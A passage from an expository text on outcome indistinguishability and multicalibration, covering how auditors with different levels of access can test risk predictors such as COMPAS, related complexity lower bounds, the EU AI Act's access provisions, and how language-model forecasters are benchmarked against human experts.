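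The argument also limits the size of the finished predictor, which consists of the starting value plus one correction per update. Each correction requires two copies of a distinguisher and a little arithmetic. If the distinguishers are circuits with at most s logic gates, the predictor needs on the order of s/ε² gates for either of the two lower levels of access. For distinguishers of 1,000 gates and a margin of 0.03, that is roughly a million gates. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the disease is, so a fairly small program can always satisfy a board with limited computing power, even if no small program could compute the true probabilities.

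Finding that program may still take a long time. Each round searches the whole class for a successful distinguisher, which is as hard as agnostic learning for an arbitrary class. The procedure also needs a lot of data, because its simplest form uses fresh patients in every round. The total is on the order of 1/ε⁴ (over a million for a margin of 0.03) multiplied by the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces that logarithm with a measure of the class's flexibility, similar to the VC dimension, so the data requirement can be manageable even for an infinite class.

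The number of cases multicalibration needs is now known up to logarithmic factors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) weights each group's ECE by the group's share of the population and takes the largest result as the error. The 2018 algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ cases to bring this error down to ε. The new paper proves that 1/ε³ cases are enough, and that this many are necessary if the number of groups can grow even slowly as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε². For an error of 0.05, multicalibration needs 8,000 cases and ordinary calibration needs 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

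The difference arises because a learner can achieve calibration alone by estimating the average rate and predicting it for everyone. The paper constructs a collection of groups for which a multicalibrated predictor must instead be close to the true probabilities. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results for single cases, because the construction has only about 1/ε types of case, so each type recurs many times in the sample.

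### A wrong prediction that no efficient test can refute

The strength of OI depends entirely on the class of distinguishers. Hu and colleagues note that if the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage equals the average gap between the prediction and $p^*$. The distinguisher with this advantage accepts patients who survived if their true chance of survival was above the prediction, and patients who died if it was below. In the migraine example's world B, where a prediction of 70% is wrong about everyone, the corresponding distinguisher has an advantage of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. But the auditor would already have to know who was going to get a migraine to specify that distinguisher.

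A practical class has to leave such distinguishers out, and Dwork and colleagues describe how a inaccurate predictor can then pass. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell from the files which patients will survive. A program that predicts 50% for everyone then passes every efficient check, although it is wrong by 50 percentage points for every patient.

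Here the files may contain the answer, unlike in the migraine example, where nothing visible separated the two kinds of people. Suppose each file has a long identification number, and a patient survives exactly when a *pseudorandom function* of that number equals 1. Such a function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell its values from coin tosses. These functions exist if one-way functions do. Someone with the key could predict every outcome and get a perfect Brier score of 0. A board without it could study millions of past patients and still not find a noticeably better prediction than 50%, which scores 0.25. A distinguisher with the key built in could easily tell the real outcomes from ones drawn using the program's probabilities, but nobody could find that distinguisher by searching.

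The example shows that repeated failures to beat 50% don't prove that the outcomes are random, although diseases aren't ciphers. The board also can't compare the program's probabilities with the true ones, $p^*$, because nobody has them, which is why OI compares outcomes. If the board could see $p^*$, one simple distinguisher would be enough. It would accept with a probability of 1 minus the gap between the outcome and the stated probability. Given the true probabilities of 0 and 1, it would always accept, and given 50% it would accept half the time.

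Dwork and colleagues describe this as both good and bad news. A learner can build a model that passes very powerful tests but is still wrong in a way that no efficient test will reveal. The error may not harm the board's immediate decisions, since no treatment rule that anyone could feasibly compute would separate the survivors from the others, but it does matter to a patient who takes 50% to be a fact about her own body.

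Limiting the class of distinguishers can also be useful. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must detect obstructions in the road. If its developers have too little data to avoid all errors, they can choose distinguishers that detect dangerous errors, such as missing a parked vehicle, but not errors about leaves. A predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest distinguisher advantage of 0.01 may then be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

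### When the board gets new information

A predictor that passes every check on today's files may fail when the files include new information. Suppose the hospital adds a blood test result to the files of patients who were all given a 50% chance of survival. Half of them test positive, and 80% of those survive, compared with 20% of the others. A distinguisher that accepts survivors with a positive test accepts 40% of the real files and 25% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.15.

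More computing power couldn't have produced this result from the old files if they didn't contain the information. A file can identify a patient uniquely and still lack the information that determines her outcome. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost anyone, apart from identical twins, but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. Someone who knows what to measure may easily add the missing fact, even if no analysis of the existing data would reveal it.

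The developers can keep the old predictor, give the distinguishers the new measurement, and resume the updates. Each update still lowers the expected Brier score, which began at 0.25, by at least 3ε²/4. As long as the patients keep coming from the same population, the total number of updates therefore can't exceed 1/(3ε²), no matter how many measurements are added later or what kind they are. With a margin of 0.03, the limit is 370 updates.

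The limit applies to the average over all patients. One patient's prediction can still rise after a blood test, fall after a scan and rise again after a genetic test, even if few other predictions change. The limit is therefore consistent with Dawid's doubt that the frequencies for one person settle on a value as the auditor adds more facts about her.

### How distinguishers differ from tests

An ignorant forecaster can pass the tests in Sandroni's theorem because those tests must pass anyone who reports the true probabilities. That requirement doesn't apply to a distinguisher, because neither of its answers counts as a pass. Outcome indistinguishability requires only that the distinguisher give each answer equally often on real and simulated outcomes.

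Suppose women and men with a certain cancer both have a 60% survival rate, but a program predicts 80% for women and 40% for men. A distinguisher could read a large batch of files, measure the difference between the two survival rates, and answer 0 with a probability equal to that difference. It would almost never answer 0 on real files, but would about 40% of the time on simulated ones. The same rule would be a bad pass-or-fail test because it would often fail a truthful forecaster if women really did survive more often.

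Dwork and colleagues show that if a test must pass truthful forecasters, it can check whether outcomes are consistent with the stated probabilities, but not whether those probabilities have a property that the real world has. Still, at the level of sample access, outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration, so a list of calibration checks on groups can replace a whole class of distinguishers.

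An ignorant forecaster can pass the distinguishers' tests if she learns each outcome before making her next prediction. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that satisfies an online version of OI on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. Like Foster and Vohra's strategy for calibration, the algorithm picks each prediction so that the whole record looks right whatever the next outcome is. After T rounds, the distinguishers' average advantage is at most on the order of 1/√T, about as small as chance would allow if the outcomes came from the predicted distributions.

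### Rainfall maps and text

Many AI systems generate outcomes more complicated than survival or death. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends OI to predictors that give each person a full distribution, for instance over the number of months a patient will live. If the predictor estimates only a mean and a variance and assumes a bell curve, but real survival times are distributed very differently, some distinguishers will succeed however accurate the two estimates are.

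Farina and Perdomo's algorithm handles such outcomes too, and one of their examples is rainfall in all 50 US states. Each day, it produces a joint distribution whose means and correlations pass the distinguishers' tests. If a storm that hits Massachusetts usually hits Rhode Island as well, the predictions reflect that. But each day's distribution puts all its probability on only 51 possible rainfall maps. A distinguisher that checked whether the actual rainfall exactly matched one of those maps would accept every simulated day and almost no real one. The guarantee covers only distinguishers that look at means and correlations, so the algorithm can satisfy all of them with an unrealistic distribution.

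The algorithm can also predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its distinguishers can be, for example, all linear functions of a fixed neural network's representation of the preceding text. If these functions and representations have a size of at most one, the average advantage after a million tokens is at most 0.004, whoever or whatever wrote the text. The guarantee doesn't cover distinguishers that check grammar or arithmetic, unless those checks are linear functions of the representation.

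Developers of language models also want to know how well a small model imitates a larger one. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) treats this as a game in which an adversary sends prompts to one of the two models and guesses which one is answering. The result applies only to a stated distribution of prompts, number of queries, amount of computation and class of adversaries, so a claim that two models are "indistinguishable" means little unless it specifies these.

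*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that ordinary training can produce a similar property without anyone choosing distinguishers. Developers train a language model to give high probability to the next token in its training text by minimizing the *loss*, the average of minus the logarithm of that probability. Each distinguisher reads the opening of a document from the training distribution, followed by k more tokens from either the same document or the model. The theorem covers every distinguisher within given limits on size and running time that is a *recurrent neural network*, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory.

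The proof resembles the audit-and-update argument. If a distinguisher has an advantage of ε over k tokens, combining it with the model gives a slightly larger model whose loss is lower by at least ε²/(4k) per token. So if the best slightly larger network doesn't improve the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists. For an advantage of 0.1 over 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.000025. The loss can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so for most model sizes, a small increase in size lowers it by less than the threshold. If the developers pick a size at random from a wide enough range, they can be 90% sure that comparing it with the next size up will rule out such a distinguisher.

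The number of nodes in the model grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the documents. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which the usual training methods don't guarantee. The bound on running time also grows exponentially with k, because the construction considers every possible continuation of k tokens. With that much time, a model could try all the possibilities to list the prime factors of a large number, as a document in the training text might. Cao and Vempala note that if factoring is hard, a language model with limited running time will fail at this once the numbers are large enough. A small distinguisher could then detect the failure by multiplying the factors.

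Even a model that met the theorem's conditions would match its training text, including any errors in it. Suppose 10% of the worked calculations in that text contain a mistake that a small network can detect. If no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.02, between 8% and 12% of the model's own calculations will contain such a mistake. A model that made such mistakes in fewer than 8% of its calculations would be more accurate, but a distinguisher could tell its calculations from those in the training text.

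## A court examining a risk tool: what access and computing power add

A court may have to rely on a risk tool whose maker keeps its method secret, whereas a hospital's board can usually ask to see the program it is reviewing. In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. The program rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

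In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into COMPAS even though he couldn't see how the program weighed them. Wisconsin judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not let them decide a sentence. The court also required a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that nobody had completed a study validating the tool on Wisconsin's population.

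In outcome indistinguishability (OI), an auditor tries to tell real outcomes from ones drawn using the predictor's probabilities. The court had less than what OI calls sample access, because it had one defendant's scores and no record of what happened to defendants with similar scores in its own state. Journalists at ProPublica came closer to sample access that year. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS reports ranks from 1 to 10, so an auditor would have to assign a probability to each rank before running an OI test.

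### What a query can show

Loomis argued that COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS uses gender only to compare each person with others of the same gender when it converts a raw score into a rank. An auditor with query access could submit Loomis's file twice, changing only the gender, and see how far the rank moves. But the rank could move under either account, so the auditor would also need the raw scores or the program's code to settle the dispute.

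Such an experiment needs no outcomes and can matter a great deal to a court. But it doesn't help a distinguisher by itself, because the program gives the same answers whether the outcome in a file is real or simulated. Queries help the distinguisher only if the answers make it easier to judge whether that particular outcome is real.

### How large a predictor has to be

Dwork and colleagues measure the strength of each kind of access by the size of a predictor that can pass the tests that access allows. They build the predictor the same way for every kind of access, by repeatedly auditing and correcting it.

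With query access, the procedure lets the distinguishers query the current version of the predictor, because the final version doesn't exist yet. If the current version passes, the procedure stops. If it fails, the correction still brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the earlier limit on the number of updates, 33 for a margin of 0.1, still holds.

The size of the predictor grows much faster, however. Suppose each distinguisher has s logic gates and makes up to q queries. A correction uses two copies of a distinguisher, and each copy must now contain q copies of the current predictor to answer its queries. If $s_t$ is the predictor's size after t updates, then

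$$s_{t+1}\le 3s+(2q+1)\,s_t .$$

If the distinguisher can make ten queries, each update can make the predictor 21 times larger. With sample access, the distinguisher uses only the prediction for the current file, which the predictor has already computed, so each update adds at most about 3s gates.

An auditor who can read the code may do more than run it. If the distinguishers may spend time proportional to the square of the program's length, each update can roughly square the predictor's size. For a margin of 0.1 and distinguishers that start at 1,000 gates, the bounds are:

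| Access | General bound on size | Bound in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample access | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ | about 100,000 gates |
| Oracle access, ten queries | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | about $10^{47}$ gates |
| Code access, squaring at each update | $s^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ | a number with about 26 billion digits |

Code access doesn't always raise the bound so much. If a distinguisher's size grows only with about the square root of the program's length, the bound is on the order of $s/\varepsilon^4$. The large increases come from distinguishers that can run the whole program or analyse it at length.

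Like the sample-access bound, the two larger bounds don't depend on how complicated the real world is. But they are upper limits on what one construction needs, and a better construction might need far less. To show that query access is more demanding, Dwork and colleagues also had to prove that no small predictor is enough.

### A ladder of harder problems

Their proof uses an artificial world in which each outcome depends on counting *cliques*, which are sets of points in a network that are all directly linked to each other. Each file contains a network of d points and a rung number. On the bottom rung, the outcome depends on the number of triangles in the network, on the next rung on the number of four-point cliques, and so on up to cliques of k points. To turn the count into an outcome of 0 or 1, the file also specifies some positions in the count's binary form, and the outcome is 1 if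 an odd number of the digits in those positions are 1.

There is one distinguisher for each rung, which ignores files from all the others. The proof moves up the ladder as follows:

1. The first distinguisher counts the triangles itself and accepts a file if the outcome is correct. It accepts every real outcome on its rung. A predictor can therefore pass only if it gives the correct outcome a high probability in nearly all of these files.
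2. The second distinguisher has to check counts of four-point cliques, which take longer to compute. It breaks the problem into triangle counts and gets those from the predictor.
3. The predictor may be wrong about some networks, possibly including the ones that the distinguisher needs. The distinguisher therefore uses a method by Goldreich and Rothblum that turns a question about one network into questions about a few random-looking ones. It repeats this several times and takes the majority answer.
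4. If the predictor passes the second distinguisher, it must be right about most files on the second rung too. The third distinguisher can then use those answers, and the argument continues to the top.

Step 2 relies on a simple identity. Let $C_i(G)$ be the number of cliques with i points in a network G, and let $G_v$ be the part of the network made up of v's neighbours. Then

$$i\cdot C_i(G)=\sum_{v} C_{i-1}(G_v).$$

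For example, among four people who all know each other, each person has three acquaintances, who form three pairs, for a total of 12 pairs. This total counts every triangle three times, once from each corner, so dividing it by three gives the correct number of triangles, four.

Step 3 keeps errors from accumulating from one rung to the next. At the margin used in the proof, a predictor that passes must be right about at least 98% of the files on the bottom rung and at least 94% on every higher rung, after its probabilities are rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy doesn't keep falling because the distinguisher turns answers that are right 94% of the time into answers that are almost certainly right before using them on the next rung.

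At the top level, the predictor must get most counts of k-point cliques right. Anyone could then combine it with the method in step 3 to count such cliques in any network, so it can't run much faster than the best algorithm for that problem.

The theorem assumes that, for some constant α, any randomized algorithm needs at least about $n^{\alpha k}$ steps to count k-point cliques in a network of n points. Under this assumption, there is a world whose files and outcomes are easy to generate, and a set of distinguishers, for which any predictor that satisfies oracle-access OI with a margin of 1/(100k) needs at least about $d^{\alpha k}$ steps. Each distinguisher runs in about $d^3$ steps and makes about d queries. The predictor's running time therefore grows exponentially with k, while the distinguishers' hardly depends on it.

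Suppose the networks have 1,000 points and the top rung counts cliques of 30, so the margin is 1/3,000. Each distinguisher takes roughly a billion steps. When Dwork and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers conjectured that α was about 0.79, which would mean that the predictor needs about $10^{71}$ steps. With sample access and distinguishers of a billion gates, about $10^{16}$ gates would always be enough. (All these figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

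A second theorem needs only the weaker assumption that BPP differs from PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and PSPACE is the class of problems that need only a modest amount of memory. The ladder here uses a PSPACE problem that Trevisan and Vadhan constructed, which has the same two properties as clique counting. Dwork and colleagues conclude that, for some world and some polynomial-time distinguishers, no polynomial-time predictor satisfies oracle-access OI.

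This theorem rests on a weaker assumption than the clique theorem, but its result is also weaker. Its outcomes may take exponential time to compute, so nature would have to produce outcomes that no practical computer could. The required margin also shrinks as the files get longer, whereas in the clique theorem it stays fixed for a given k.

### Does the theorem justify query access?

Dwork and colleagues argue that their result gives a scientific basis for the political demand that auditors at least be able to query the risk tools courts use. The theorem does prove that queries can make an auditor with limited computing power much stronger. In the clique world, some predictor of moderate size passes every sample-access check that uses a given amount of computation, but every predictor of that size fails a query-access check that uses a similar amount.

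But queries help in that world for an unusual reason. The distinguisher uses the predictor's correct answers to easier questions to check harder answers that it lacks the computing power to check alone. This requires a predictor that can perform a difficult computation and an auditor who has an exact formula for how one case's outcome depends on others. Nobody has such a formula for criminal behaviour. If COMPAS gives one defendant a 60% risk, an auditor can't use its answers about 1,000 other people to calculate whether that defendant will reoffend.

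The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that queries may add nothing to the tests of an ordinary risk tool's probabilities. It also covers only what an auditor can do within a fixed amount of time. In the clique world, an auditor with enough computing power could count the cliques directly and wouldn't need to query the predictor.

In the clique world, no reasonably fast predictor passes the test, so failing it doesn't show that the developer could have done better. A court that rejected every tool that failed some query-based test might be left with none, having rejected even the best tool that anybody could feasibly build.

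The paper also does not prove that reading a tool's code reveals more than querying the tool. The upper bound for code access is much larger than the one for query access, but the lower bound uses only queries. Even for queries, the upper and lower bounds do not match. For a margin of ε, the upper bound has an exponent on the order of 1/ε², while the clique theorem shows only that an exponent on the order of 1/ε is necessary.

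The better arguments for giving a court's experts query access don't depend on complexity theory. The experts could measure how much a score depends on gender or address, and check that the program still gives the scores in the company's records. They could also score people whose outcomes they know but the company has never seen, which would give them a test set that the developer can't have used in training.

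### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clique theorem depends on the assumption that clique counting is hard, and some of the support for that assumption has disappeared. Part of it came from the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, one must decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. ETH was the conjecture that any algorithm for this needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c > 0. A counting version was the same conjecture for finding the number of solutions.

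Dwork and colleagues cited two earlier proofs about k-point cliques. The first showed that finding them in $n^{o(k)}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than k, would refute ETH. The second showed that counting them that fast would refute the counting version of ETH. Both clique problems are therefore hard if the two hypotheses are true.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions, as OpenAI's does, so the counting version is false as well. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new running time is

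$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The old proofs now give no reason to think that clique counting is hard. They don't suggest it is easy either, because they show that a fast clique algorithm would yield a fast 3-SAT algorithm, not the reverse. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the general point that the failure of ETH doesn't make its implications false. He adds that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because rewriting them as 3-SAT often adds too many variables.

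Clique counting has become faster since then. The classic method uses fast matrix multiplication and takes about $n^{\omega k/3}$ steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two matrices. *The Role of Regularity in (Hyper-)Clique Detection* (2025) gives ω < 2.372 and states the conjecture that no algorithm has an exponent smaller than ωk/3. The value of 0.79 for α came from this exponent. In November 2026, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted the conjecture. *Counting $6$-Cliques in $O(n^{5.97})$ time and $O(\log n)$ space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026) reports that the new algorithm takes $n^{(\omega/3-c)k}$ steps for some constant c > 0, once k is large enough.

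This refutes the sharpest version of the lower bound, in which a predictor needs almost exactly as much time as the old clique algorithm. The general theorem still holds with a smaller α, because the new exponent is still proportional to k. If c were 0.01, for example, the exponent for cliques of 30 would fall from 23.7 to 23.4, and the predictor in the earlier example would need about $10^{70}$ steps instead of $10^{71}$. The theorem would be empty only if someone found an algorithm whose exponent stops growing with k or grows much more slowly.

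Several assumptions still point to hardness, though each has a drawback:

- **The Satisfiability Hypothesis.** This older and weaker relative of ETH dates from 1990 and is consistent with the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH survive under it with slightly smaller exponents. But it can't detect logarithmic factors in an exponent, so it doesn't restore the strongest bounds for clique problems.
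- **The k × k Clique Hypothesis.** Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, proposed this to fill that gap. The problem is to decide whether a network whose points form a k × k grid has a clique with one point from each row, and the hypothesis is that this takes more than $2^{o(k\log k)}$ steps. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) notes that it again rules out finding k-point cliques in $n^{o(k)}$ steps, even with an extra factor that depends only on k. The new clique algorithm doesn't contradict it. But it is an assumption about cliques themselves, so it is less independent evidence than ETH was.
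- **FPT ≠ W[1].** This standard assumption means, roughly, that no fixed exponent works for cliques of every size. It would be enough to show that a predictor sometimes needs far longer than its distinguishers. But it allows the exponent to grow very slowly with k, so it doesn't support the figures in the example.

The theorem based on PSPACE does not depend on ETH, so it is unaffected. Dwork and colleagues also suggested replacing clique counting with algebraic versions of two other problems, orthogonal vectors and k-SUM, but that alternative is less attractive now. The hardness of orthogonal vectors rested on a stronger form of ETH, which was refuted along with it, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists the 3SUM Hypothesis among those that other researchers refuted with the help of AI within a few weeks. After so many refutations, the lack of a known fast algorithm is weaker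 evidence of hardness than it seemed in 2020.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't change what an auditor can compute in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. With a million variables, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ in the running time is about 0.97 (using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants), so the exponent is almost as large as before. The theorems about predictors also concern large inputs, and they never guaranteed that any particular tool of practical size would be hard to build.

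### Finding the group that fails

An auditor with complete access still has to find the tool's errors. Suppose each defendant's file contains 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person has a job or an earlier conviction. For each fact, the auditor can define a group by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring the answer, which gives $3^{40}$ groups, or about 12 billion billion.

As with the medical board, the main obstacle is computing time, not data. With about 9,500 files, the auditor can estimate the share of people who both belong to a given group and reoffend. The estimates would all be within 5 percentage points at once, with 95% confidence. But a computer that checked a billion groups a second would take about 385 years to check them all. The auditor could finish in moments by checking only the roughly 82,000 groups defined by three facts or fewer, but would miss any error that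 appears only in groups defined by more than three.

The auditor could search more cleverly, but would still need a rule that predicts where outcomes will be above or below the tool's probabilities. If the tool gives everyone a 50% risk, for example, this means a rule that predicts reoffending better than chance. Finding such a rule is agnostic learning, a notoriously hard problem that also limits tests of ordinary calibration. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that the search can't avoid this problem for an arbitrary collection of groups.

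For example, suppose the files contain 200 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. About 100 of them are on a secret list, and people reoffend 90% of the time if an odd number of the listed facts are true and 10% of the time otherwise. A prediction of 50% is wrong by 40 points for everyone, yet any group defined by fewer facts than the list contains has a reoffending rate of exactly 50%. An auditor who knew the list could expose the error with about 100 files. An auditor who didn't would face a problem known as learning parity with noise, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base encryption schemes on.

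Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that if an efficient agnostic learner exists for a collection of groups, there is an efficient way to build a predictor that is calibrated within all of them. An auditor can therefore get a meaningful guarantee by choosing groups simple enough to search, as long as the court understands that the guarantee covers only those groups.

Querying the tool doesn't remove this difficulty. An auditor can get scores for a million invented defendants, but those defendants have no outcomes to compare with the scores. Code access may help a little more, because it could show which facts the program ignores. Groups defined by those facts are a sensible place to start looking.

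The figure of 9,500 applies when the auditor chooses all the groups before looking at the outcomes. If the auditor keeps using the same files and chooses each new group based on earlier results, chance patterns in the sample can look like real errors. Using fresh data for each round avoids this, as it does when a developer updates a predictor. Methods from *differential privacy*, which limit how much each answer reveals about the sample, allow some reuse.

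### How much data the auditor needs

Instead of counting distinguishers, Hu and colleagues measure the flexibility of the class by its *fat-shattering dimension*, a version of the VC dimension that ignores differences smaller than a chosen margin. This dimension determines the sample size if nothing is known about the true probabilities. Hu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no finite sample can give a guarantee for a class whose dimension is infinite at the relevant margin.

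An auditor who knows something in advance may need much less data. Suppose everyone agrees that people convicted of one minor offence never reoffend, but nothing is known about the other defendants. Distinguishers that examine only the minor offenders require no data, because any predictor consistent with this knowledge passes them. If the distinguishers examine only the other defendants, the developer may have to learn almost every true probability in that group. These two classes of distinguishers can be equally large and complicated, so the right sample size cannot be determined from the distinguishers alone.

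Hu and colleagues deal with this by counting only the predictors that the distinguishers can meaningfully tell apart. The count covers a class that the auditor knows contains the true predictor, and the auditor must also know how common each kind of file is. The logarithm of the count, called the *metric entropy*, determines the sample size up to factors that depend on the margin. Counting how many distinguishers differ meaningfully on those predictors gives essentially the same answer.

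The result depends heavily on the assumption that the true predictor belongs to the class. Dropping this assumption and asking only for a result close to the best in the class can make outcome indistinguishability require far more data, whereas in ordinary classification the same measure still determines the sample size. A court has little reason to accept the assumption, since nobody knows what form the true risk of reoffending takes.

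### What the law lets an auditor see

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access that the Wisconsin court did not have. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a *general-purpose* AI model, such as a large language model, to assess whether the provider complies with the Act when its documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, so the Commission can request both oracle access and code access. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and fine a provider that refuses access.

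Source code may reveal less than the term "code access" suggests. A language model's code can be fairly short, and its answers depend mostly on its *weights*, the billions of numbers produced by training. Under Dwork and colleagues' definition, the auditor receives a complete description of the predictor, which would have to include the weights. Article 92 doesn't mention weights by name, so the Commission would have to rely on the phrase "further appropriate technical means" to obtain them.

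The Act treats systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending as *high-risk*, so a tool like COMPAS falls under different rules from a general-purpose model. Article 74 gives national regulators access to the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Article 86 gives a defendant in Loomis's position only a right to an explanation of the part the system played in the decision, not a right to query it.

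The test data may be the most valuable of these for checking probabilities because it can include outcomes, such as who went on to reoffend, which a regulator can't learn from an interface or source code. Without outcomes, a regulator with full access to a model could study how it produces a 70% risk estimate but couldn't check whether 70% of the people given that estimate reoffend.

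## A language model that states its confidence: accuracy and belief

Someone testing a language model can ask it hundreds of questions about the next few months and score the answers as events unfold, whereas a court may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffends. Several organizations run such tests in public, and the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The scores measure how accurate a model's stated probabilities are, but finding out whether the model believes them requires other evidence.

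### Live tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval, in which bots built on language models compete with ten professional forecasters, or "Pros". In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, and the organizers hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The organizers then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared this team with the Pros.

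The score depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros'. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%, for example, the bots score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
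|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so it could easily be luck, but this doesn't show that the teams are equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction, so either team could have a real advantage that the comparison didn't detect. The margin in spring was smaller, at 3.6 points, but even with that amount of variation, the organizers would need about 1,650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, which is what they measured that spring.

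The result also depends on picking the best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

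Another live benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

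The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different, later questions. Scores on different questions aren't directly comparable, so on market questions the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally do better when they discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. But the Institute also warns that the old baseline is becoming less reliable, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

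A more serious problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each market question. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model that copies a good price gets a good score without knowing anything about the subject. Dominus (2026) estimates in *The Copier Line* that 75% of leaderboard entries do no better on market questions than someone who submits that price unchanged. ForecastBench's own test models were barely better than always answering 50% when they didn't see the price. Seeing it improved their forecasts greatly, but they still did worse than if they had copied it.

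Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market, with Brier scores better by 0.022 and 0.017. Both differences are statistically significant on their own, but not after Dominus corrects for having tested 527 entries. The comparison was demanding because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters received.

### Leaked answers, correlated questions and short horizons

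In a live tournament, nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. Developers who don't want to wait use *backtests*, in which they ask a model about past events as if they were still in the future. The answers can leak to the model in unexpected ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is now 2025, and that the question has an answer, can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Search tools can also leak information. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, they got results about US politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021.

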